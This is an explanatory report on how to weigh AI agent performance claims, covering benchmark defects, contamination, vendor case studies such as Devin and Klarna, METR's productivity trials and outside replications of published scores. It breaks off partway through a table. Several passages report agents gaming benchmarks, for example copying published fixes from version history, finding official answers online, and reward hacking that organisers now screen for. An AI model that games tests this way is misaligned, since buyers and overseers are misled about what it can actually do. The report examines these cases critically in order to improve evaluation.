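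A high place on a leaderboard is valuable advertising for a small company. OpenBlock cited its position to both investors and customers in its *Terminal Bench Leaderboard as of August 2025*. The three cases came to light on a public leaderboard, where others could inspect the submissions. They are weak evidence about how often large developers alter tests, but outsiders are much less likely to notice an altered test when a developer runs the benchmark privately.

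Terminal-Bench's organisers now require a full record of every passing run, and an AI judge checks these records for reward hacking. For Terminal-Bench 3.0, they also moved grading to a separate environment that the agent can't reach and told agents not to look for solutions online. They call that instruction "surprisingly effective".

### Checklists and repairs

Researchers have written checklists to help benchmark designers find these faults. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers task validity (an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested), outcome validity (a pass means the agent succeeded), and how openly the designers report a benchmark's limits. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*,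 offer 30 yes-or-no questions about eight types of flaw, such as answers supplied with the test. They also built an auditing tool that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task. This shows that an agent could exploit such flaws, but it isn't evidence that vendors' agents have done so.

Checking a benchmark before release isn't enough. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI review and deliberate attempts to exploit it, yet within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair that produced version 2.1 and reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Of those 28, 57% had instructions that didn't match the tests, 43% were affected by a change outside the benchmark, such as in a software package or a website, and 29% gave the agent too little time, memory or computing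 power. Some tasks had more than one defect.

As in OpenAI's audits, the defects mostly made agents look worse. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most from the repair, 12.1 points, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). Five tasks on which the old graders had often rejected correct solutions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The repair made a few other tasks stricter because their old versions had given credit for wrong work, and the two weakest of the 19 agents tested scored lower after the repair.

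### When the ranking survives

The repair changed the agents' scores much more than their ranking. Buchanan and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.958 between the old and new rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. No agent moved more than three places.

A faulty benchmark can still rank agents correctly if its errors affect all of them about equally. Suppose agents A and B would score $s_A$ and $s_B$ on a sound test, and that leaks and faults add $e_A$ and $e_B$ to their scores. If A is the better agent, it stays ahead on the faulty test as long as

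$$s_A - s_B > e_B - e_A$$

An impossible task lowers every agent's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. Most of the defects in Terminal-Bench also affected all agents about equally. The agents varied widely in skill, from below 40% upwards, so the gaps between them were usually larger than the differences in how much the defects distorted their scores.

Leaked answers help some agents much more than others. In Cursor's sealed test on SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort beat Composer 2.5 by 4.5 points. With open access, Composer gained 7.5 points and Opus 4.6 only 0.3, so Composer led by 2.8. Across the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists, the Spearman correlation between open and sealed scores works out to about 0.76. When Cursor sealed the environment, Composer fell from ninth to last and Opus 4.6 rose from fifteenth to eighth,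 but the same seven entries filled the top seven places in both tests.

Contamination also helps some agents more than others if one model saw more of the tasks in training than another. An altered test is the extreme case, since it helps only the agent whose maker altered it.

A high correlation also leaves room for many small changes in rank. With 19 agents, the correlation would still be 0.958 if twelve of them each moved two places. Such changes matter most near the top of a leaderboard, where scores tend to be close. For version 2.1 of its benchmark, Terminal-Bench reports 79.3% for Grok 4.5, 78.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. One more percentage point would put either of the other two ahead of Grok, and each of the 89 tasks is worth slightly more than that.

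## Demonstrations, customer stories and reported time savings

A demonstration or customer story usually describes one case in which the agent worked, often with a figure for the time or money it saved, whereas even a faulty benchmark also counts failures. Even if the story is completely accurate, a buyer still doesn't know how the agent performed in the cases the vendor didn't choose, or what would have happened without it.

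### What a success story leaves out

Cognition (2026), which sells the coding agent Devin, told several such stories on 3 December, when it announced an investment valuing it at $78 billion. It said that the clothing retailer Gap had recovered millions in sales that it would otherwise have lost to downtime, and that Citi had given Devin to 14,000 engineers and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30%. It also quoted an engineer at Mercor, the company that runs the APEX-SWE benchmark, who said of the productivity gain that "10 to 15 times is a lower bound".

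Cognition picked these three customers from a much larger number. It could have found three happy ones even if Devin had helped only one customer in fifty, so the stories are weak evidence of what a typical customer gets.

These customer stories also lack a comparison with what would have happened without the agent. Gap's figure depends on an estimate of how long its systems would have stayed down without Devin, and Citi might have cut some of its vendor contracts anyway. Even a complete list of Cognition's customers wouldn't provide that comparison, because nobody can observe the same company over the same months without the agent. The usual substitute is to ask staff how long the work would have taken them, and their answers can be badly wrong.

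One genuine example proves that an agent can do a task. This was useful to know in early 2024, when few people had seen software complete a programming job on its own.

### Devin's launch in 2024

Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, announced Devin on 12 March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024). He called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" and showed examples of it building a website, repairing bugs and fine-tuning a language model. The only test result he gave was that Devin had solved 13.86% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, the benchmark from which OpenAI later selected the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% for models that were given the exact files to edit.

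Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) followed three days later with most of the details a reader needs to judge the score. To save time, Cognition drew 570 of the 2,294 problems at random, and Devin solved 79. The 95% interval for that result is about 11% to 17%, so a lucky sample can't explain the lead over earlier systems. Devin had 45 minutes per problem and no human help. Cognition deleted the later version history from the test environment, a precaution missing when Cursor tested agents on SWE-bench Pro two years later. Cognition also checked the successful runs by hand for copied fixes and published Devin's code changes.

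The comparison with earlier systems was less direct, because their scores came from models that received some files and had to write a fix, whereas Devin could explore the whole project and run tests. Cognition acknowledged this. Devin also solved 23% of a sample of 100 problems when it could see the tests it had to pass, but Cognition left that higher score out of the announcement.

The video of a paid job caused more trouble. Wu wrote that Cognition had tried giving Devin real jobs from the freelance site Upwork and that "it could do those too". According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client in the video had asked for detailed instructions for running existing computer vision models on an Amazon cloud server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the post, which mentioned the models but not the request for instructions, and told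 it to figure out the rest. Devin got a model running and wrote a report on the output, which the client hadn't requested.

Critics found other problems. An error that Devin appeared to catch in the client's code was in a file that Devin had created itself. Devin took many hours, while the host of the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs took about 30 minutes to do the job the client had described. A search box in the video contained the words "road damage", which suggests that Cognition had searched for a particular kind of job.

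The accusation of lying is a little too strong. According to the caption in Wu's post, Devin wrote and debugged code to run a computer vision model and compiled a report, and it did. But the sentence above the caption was misleading, because most readers would take "real jobs" to mean that Devin had delivered what a client wanted.

### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Answer.AI, a small AI research company, gave Devin 20 tasks from its own work and described each one in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, published in January 2025. The company counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results.

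Devin copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets and built a planet tracker for a team member who sent all the instructions by phone. The third success was a set of research notes on building a Discord bot. The code wasn't fully correct, but the team only wanted the general idea. The failures included web scraping, connecting two applications, and reviewing a blog post. One inconclusive task turned out to be impossible, but Devin worked on it for more than a day and invented features that the hosting service didn't have.

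The account also compares doing the same task with and without the agent, which customer stories don't do. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a new feature, gave up, and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. A vendor might well log that session as hours of engineering work by the agent.

Three successes in 20 is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 36%, so 20 tasks are too few to distinguish an agent that succeeds one time in ten from one that succeeds one time in three. The tasks also weren't a random sample of programming work. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, tools that Answer.AI relies on and most programmers have never used. A team with more ordinary tools might have had more successes, though Answer.AI's team reported fewer such problems with Cursor, which the programmer directs at each step.

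The benchmark score and the field result agree, since a 13.86% success rate implies about three successes in 20 tasks. The closeness is partly luck, given the wide interval and the different tasks, but Answer.AI's result gives no reason to think Cognition's score was inflated. The score did not justify the words "software engineer", because an employer would not accept a human engineer who failed at six tasks out of seven. Jia Wu (2026), an engineering lead at Cognition, recalls in the talk *How Forward Deployed Engineering is done at Cognition* how quickly the excitement of 2024 gave way to disappointment about practical usefulness.

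### Devin in 2026

These results are out of date. Cognition has since changed the product many times, and the best agents have gone from solving 14% of SWE-bench problems to solving more than 80% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

The best outside evidence on the current Devin comes from public pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge (accept) or close. Amplifying's *Devin*, a page of usage statistics, counts 83,590 public pull requests by Devin in the eight weeks to 18 October 2026, of which users merged 58,822, or 70.4%. Amplifying's earlier figure, for the eight weeks to 16 August, was 60.3%. The software review site G2 lists Cognition's own figure as about 67%, up from about 34%.

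A merged pull request is weaker evidence of good work than it seems. About 87% of the merged pull requests had no review on GitHub before merging, and in a sample of 120, the median time from opening to merging was 23 minutes. In repositories that belong to a company or have at least ten stars, a person other than the author reviewed about half. For many of the others, a merge probably means that the person who asked Devin for the change was happy with it, perhaps after trying it out. The maintainers in METR's study of SWE-bench fixes applied a stricter standard.

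The 70% and Answer.AI's 15% therefore don't measure the same thing. Answer.AI was testing what Devin could do, whereas the 70% comes from regular users, who have learned which tasks it handles. Most of the people it disappointed have stopped using it. Devin has almost certainly improved a great deal since January 2025, but we can't tell how much from these two numbers.

In another comparison, from April 2026, Greptile (2026) found that Devin's 6,159 pull requests averaged 2.11 rounds of review before merging, compared with 2.21 for those by human programmers. The number of rounds rises steeply with the size of the change, from 1.27 for changes of under ten lines to 3.54 for those of a thousand or more, so Devin may have matched human programmers only because its changes were smaller.

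None of this covers Devin Bots, which Cognition launched in November 2026. According to Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*, they can oversee a software project for days or weeks. A merge rate for single changes is a poor guide to whether an agent can be left alone that long.

### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents (Fortune, 2024). The assistant ran on OpenAI's models. In its first month it handled 2.3 million conversations, about two-thirds of Klarna's chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

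In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight when organising customer service, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people for support again. It also kept its AI agent, although many retellings say it dropped the agent and went back to humans. By early 2026 Klarna estimated that the AI agent was doing the work of more than 850 full-time human agents. Meanwhile, it was turning human support into a premium service for some customers. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said that a growing share of Klarna's staff would be supporting customers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*).

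The higher count and the admission about quality are compatible, because "the work of N agents" is a measure of volume. One way to calculate it is

$$N = \frac{C \times h \times t}{T}$$

where C is the number of conversations the AI agent handles in a month, h is the share that staff would otherwise have handled, t is the staff time each would have taken, and T is the time one employee works in a month.

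Klarna's figure of 700 employees could be too low or too high. If it is based on the first month's 2.3 million conversations, and an employee works 160 hours a month, it implies about three minutes of staff time per conversation. That isn't unreasonable for simple questions, especially if employees handle several chats at once. If a typical conversation would have taken an employee six minutes, the AI agent did the work of about 1,400 people. But if half of the customers would otherwise have found the answer on a help page, the figure falls back to about 700.

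The formula also counts every conversation equally, however well it was handled. A customer who gives up after a useless answer adds as much to N as one who gets a refund, unless the company excludes such conversations. Siemiatkowski's admission suggests that this mattered at Klarna. If 700 people would have given better answers, the AI agent's work wasn't quite equivalent to theirs.

Klarna's financial results are firmer evidence, but they cover the whole company. In February 2026, Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% and its revenue had grown by 104% since the end of 2022, and it credited productivity gains from AI. Anyone can check the headcount and revenue in its accounts. But Klarna had also stopped hiring, so its headcount would have fallen as people left even if its support agent worked poorly, and the accounts don't separate the effect of the hiring freeze from that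 of AI.

### METR's randomised trials

A randomised trial provides the comparison that a customer story lacks. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with sixteen experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Yet even though they were recording their hours, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, a gap of 39 percentage points, as Dubach (2026) notes. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and developers who already knew their projects well, and it is out of date. The mistaken belief still matters when reading customer stories, because most reported time savings come from people's own estimates.

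METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the raw results along with a warning that they were unreliable:

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
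| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The trial broke down because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

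Such choices can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours alone and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, though it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, also suggests a larger speed-up, estimating 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

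People have also misquoted the update in the other direction. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The 18% estimate comes from the ten returning developers, and its interval includes zero.

### Time savings measured without a control group

Since then METR has tried cheaper methods. In one study, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of work without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

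METR treats these ratios as a rough upper bound on productivity gains. People give AI the tasks it is good at, and they also take on work they wouldn't have bothered with before, which made up about 3.5 of 8 pull requests in one small sample. They also spend much of the day on other things. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings has done 20 hours' work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.

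METR (2026) also found a difference between speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers that it ran from February to April. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. A researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week and still gain little if the project didn't need one. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

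Seven survey respondents made claims similar to the Mercor engineer's "10 to 15 times", giving answers of at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two cases are very few, and Devin may suit Mercor's work unusually well. But a tenfold gain should leave visible evidence, which a buyer can ask to see.

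Cognition has gone further than most vendors in backing its claimed time savings financially. In June, Wu (2026) announced a guarantee in *AI should earn its keep* that gives a customer up to $10 million in credits if Devin delivers less engineering value than the customer pays for. The offer is for enterprise customers with large deployments that meet certain requirements, according to Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee*. The credits pay for more use of Devin.

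Cognition also measures the time savings itself. An AI agent reads the record of each completed session, discards sessions that led to no merged change or other useful result, and estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed for each of the rest. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) tests this method on 233 sessions for which Devin's users had also estimated the hours. About half of the AI's estimates were within a factor of two of the user's. Over thousands of sessions, errors of that size should mostly cancel out.

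However, they cancel out only relative to the users' estimates, which may be wrong. The first version of the system gave estimates about half as high as the users', so Cognition roughly doubled them. In METR's first trial, developers thought the work would have taken 1.25 times as long without AI, but it would have taken 0.84 times as long, so they overestimated the time without AI by about 50%. If Devin's users overestimate by as much, the corrected hours are too high by a similar proportion.

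Cognition makes some cautious choices that work against this. It assumes that the human engineer already has the right expertise, and the users' estimates add up to 1.4 times its corrected total. On these figures, the two errors would nearly cancel. But the method doesn't count bugs found after a merge, and Cognition's description doesn't mention subtracting the time staff spend reviewing Devin's work. The guarantee is much better evidence than a testimonial, since Cognition loses money if its own measurements come out badly, but it is weaker evidence than a trial in which someone else measures the time.

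### Code written by Claude

AI developers also cite how much code their own agents write. In documents for its share offering in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code contributed to its codebase in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Anthropic's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item.

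A false number in such a filing could seriously harm a company, so the counts are probably accurate, but they are harder to interpret. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and contributes 4,500 now. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of today's lines, the engineer wrote 450, more than four times the old total. That is implausible at a company where, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June, one engineer hadn't written a line in five months. Either Claude's share is closer to 98%, which "more than 90%" allows, or the two figures measure different things.

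The figure of 45 is also hard to reconcile with an earlier one. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping 8 times as much code per quarter as they averaged in 2021–2025. If both figures used the same measure, code per engineer would have risen more than fivefold in about a quarter. New models may account for part of that. The baselines also differ, because the June average includes 2025, when AI was already adding code, and is higher as a result. Second-hand reports give other baselines for the 8. The Next Web compares it with 2024, and *RSI Is the New AGI* compares it with the first quarter of 2023.

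The volume of code is a poor measure of productivity, because a mechanical change can touch thousands of lines in an afternoon and a two-line fix may take hours to find. In Cognition's data, the number of lines changed explained only 27% of the variation in how long users thought a task would have taken by hand. METR found a somewhat stronger relation, 46%, for one staff member's daily totals. Anthropic warned in June, in a passage that FindTube quotes, that its figure of 8 almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

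Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes a share c of working time and becomes s times as fast, while everything else stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}$$

Cognition's review of Devin's performance in 2025, which the technology reseller WWT republished, puts c at 20%, and Dubach puts it at 25% to 35%. With s = 45, the whole job becomes 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. That range is probably too low for Anthropic, because its agents now also investigate bugs, run experiments and check other code. But it shows that a 45-fold increase in code is compatible with either a modest or a very large gain in productivity.

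The figures are good evidence for the narrower claim that most of the agent's code is useful to Anthropic. The company's products have to work every day, and letting an agent write nearly all of its code, under human direction, would make no sense if most of that code were useless. Other companies may not get the same benefit. Anthropic's engineers work at the company that makes the model, while a bank might have thirty-year-old software and strict limits on AI spending.

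One of Anthropic's less famous numbers comes closer to measuring productivity. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, in April 2026 the company shipped more than 800 fixes to its API, the interface through which other software uses Claude, and reduced errors there by a factor of 1,000. Customers would notice that result, however many lines of code it took. Engineers estimated that the fixes would have taken people four years without AI. That estimate has the same weakness as the ones in METR's trial. Also, without AI the company would probably have fixed only the worst few dozen bugs.

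## What happens when outsiders repeat the tests

Outsiders can repeat a benchmark, though not a customer story such as Gap's. Developers' reports seldom include outside evaluations. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Twenty-two took at least some of their comparison scores from other reports, which may have used a different test setup.

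### Three kinds of check

Running the same test in the same setup, with the same tasks, product version, harness and settings, checks only reproducibility.

Running the same test in another setup shows how much of the score depends on the vendor's harness and settings. For claims about a model, this is mostly a check of validity. "This model solves 60% of the tasks" is hard to defend if the model solves only 40% in every other harness. The check also gives buyers who plan to use a different harness some idea of how well the result would carry over. A lower score doesn't mean the vendor's number was false.

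An outsider can check whether a score reflects a general skill by testing the agent on new tasks of the same type. An agent that has memorised answers, or that happens to suit one benchmark's quirks, will do worse on them. New tasks therefore test broad claims such as "our agent can use websites", and only a trial on the buyer's own work gives better evidence of whether the skill carries over to other tasks. But the new tasks may also be harder than the old ones, so scores can fall even if the vendor did nothing wrong.

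### Epoch AI's eight comparisons

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with scores from its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models date from 2023 to 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
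| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score and called the result significant if it was above 1.96 or below -1.96. The largest result was 1 in size, so none was significant.

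The test could only have caught large exaggerations, because with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high to count as significantly different. Smaller gaps tended to favour the developers. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. These seven exclude Mistral's score. Mistral didn't publish one for GPQA, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The pattern could be luck, since at least six of seven differences would favour the developer about 6% of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. A developer could also gain about 1.1 points on average by running the test twice and publishing the better result, if runs vary with a standard error of 2 points.

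A score of 73% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.1 points just because another 198 questions might have been easier or harder. Epoch AI and the developers used the same questions, so their scores should agree more closely than the standard errors suggest. Comparing answers question by question would reveal smaller gaps than comparing overall scores, but developers would have to publish those answers.

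The result is good evidence that leading developers don't add ten points to their GPQA scores. It is much weaker evidence about agents, because an outsider repeating a multiple-choice test has no tools, websites or time limits to set up differently.

### SWE-bench Pro in two harnesses

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit unrelated to the US government's CAISI, ran a similar check on an agent benchmark. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares developers' reported scores with CAIS's own runs on the 731 public tasks. CAIS ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and all the models in Terminus-2, a plain harness that offers only a command line.

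| Model | Reported by developer | CAIS, Codex | CAIS, plain harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | not run | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | not run | 51.4% |

The Codex runs come closest to repeating the same test in the same setup, and they scored 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's figures. CAIS describes this as reproducing the reported numbers, which seems fair, since scores from an unchanged setup can differ by several points from run to run. CAIS also found agents copying published fixes, so it hid the version history and blocked access to GitHub, which hosts the projects. If OpenAI's environment was more open, some of its passes may have come from copying, which could also explain part of the gap. Cursor's sealed re-runs lowered GPT-5.4's score on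 a related benchmark by a similar amount.

The plain harness made a much larger difference, mostly to the small models. GPT-5.4 mini scored 16 points below its reported figure and GPT-5.4 nano 15 points below, compared with 7 for the full model. OpenAI's figure of 54.4% for GPT-5.4 mini is close to reproducible, but it would badly mislead a company that buys the model to run in its own simple harness.

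Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in the outside test than Anthropic had reported, even though CAIS had blocked the obvious ways to copy answers. Anthropic may have used a less suitable harness or had an unlucky run. The outside test also reversed a ranking. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures but trails it by 6.2 in the plain harness.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

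A team led from Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) because so few agents had been tested on the same benchmark in the same setup. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) covers nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Before HAL, only two of the nine had results for four or more of the team's chosen models in the same harness.

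The team ran nine models on these benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts in total, for about $40,000. The HAL software spreads the attempts over hundreds of virtual machines, logs every call to the model and records the cost. On some benchmarks the researchers also changed the harness while keeping the model and tasks the same.

Harnesses built for a specific benchmark usually beat the general-purpose one, as in Donahue's comparisons, so a buyer whose work doesn't resemble any benchmark should probably expect a result closer to the general-purpose score. Zhang and colleagues cite a single model whose score varied by nearly 48 points on HAL's small coding benchmark. Higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On one set of web tasks, GPT-5 in one harness scored about two points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in another, and its run cost $171 compared with $1,577 for Claude.

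Some problems were visible in the logs but not in the scores. In eight cases on one benchmark, an agent had found the official answers online. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, a failure that web benchmarks typically score the same as declining to answer. In roughly 40% of failed attempts on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, so some of those failures may not have been its fault.

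HAL mostly used its own harnesses, so its results are better evidence of how scores vary with the setup than of whether vendors' numbers are reproducible. One of its scores was also far too low. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, and HAL reported 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did much better in Claude Code. The team confirmed a score of 78%, and correcting faulty grading raised it to 95%.

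The benchmark's developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range was that single number, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Nobody had noticed this fault when the best agents scored about 20%, because those agents failed most tasks for other reasons.

Princeton University's *HAL* team had assumed that one harness would suit every model about equally. Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in HAL's harness than in Claude Code, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% when the team switched it to Claude Code. According to the *HAL* page, the team has now paused adding new models and is working on measures of reliability.

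### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark created by Epoch AI. Most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result for o3, about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

The two tests differed in at least three ways:

- The model. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said that the released o3 was "a different model tuned for chat/product use".
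- The computing power. Dataconomy quotes OpenAI's chief research officer as saying that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.
- The problems. Epoch AI used a newer version of the benchmark with 290 problems, and thought OpenAI might have used an older one with 180, according to Gizmo Tech Guru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025).

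Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness.

The new problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 were solved. If the newer version kept all 180, and the released o3 solved the same 45 but none of the added problems, it would still have scored 15.5%. The rest of the drop must have come from the model, the computing power or the harness. OpenAI's 25% may well have been accurate for the system it tested, but it was a poor guide to how the released model would perform.

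The dispute was worse because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to only 50 problems, a set it was still finalising. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it and asked before the benchmark's launch in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement.

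A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The other differences could also produce a lower score from Epoch AI, so the lower score isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders had no way to check whether it did. Epoch AI still published a figure that embarrassed OpenAI, despite OpenAI's funding.

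Some figures in OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, all now long out of date, changed after publication, which made it hard to tell which ones an outsider should check. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for Astra on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. The score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the same test was 87.8% at first, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. Astra's lead was therefore about 10, 20 or 15 points, depending on when someone read the page. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few points.

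### New tasks for web agents

By early 2025, some web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser, had reported scores close to 90% on a benchmark called WebVoyager. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on 300 other tasks across 136 websites, and at least two people judged each attempt. Three of the agents had published WebVoyager scores that allow a comparison:

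| Agent | Reported on WebVoyager | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 87% | 61.3% |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| Emergence AI's Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |

Much of the drop occurred because the new tasks were harder. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of the new tasks. The researchers also told the agents not to use Google Search. On the easy new tasks, which take a person at most five steps, Operator still succeeded 83% of the time.

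Harder tasks don't fully explain why some agents' scores fell so much further than others'. Browser Use had reported a slightly higher score than Operator but solved half as many of the new tasks, and its WebVoyager test had been lenient. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) found that Browser Use's developers had removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. They had also rechecked the attempts that an automatic grader marked as failed or unknown but not those it marked as successful, so corrections could only raise the score. Another vendor, Skyvern, changed a task that asked for a five-star cookie recipe to ask for one with at least 4.5 stars.

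Operator scored 68.6% in Akkil and colleagues' own test, ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. They contrast this with OpenAI's figure of 87%, but they had replaced easy tasks with harder ones and counted a task as failed if the agent completed it on the wrong website, so the 18-point gap doesn't measure how much OpenAI exaggerated. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, whose own Agent-E fell by 45 points on Xue and colleagues' new tasks, while Operator fell by 26.

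These agents are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far better, but the change in ranking is still a useful warning. It also happens with office work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) tested models on routine jobs such as extracting data from text files and databases. Small Qwen3 models did far worse than the older Qwen2.5-72B, although they had beaten it on benchmarks that Qwen's developers published.

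### Finished coding products in 2026

Vals AI has tested a few finished coding products alongside models in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Harness or product | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
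| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
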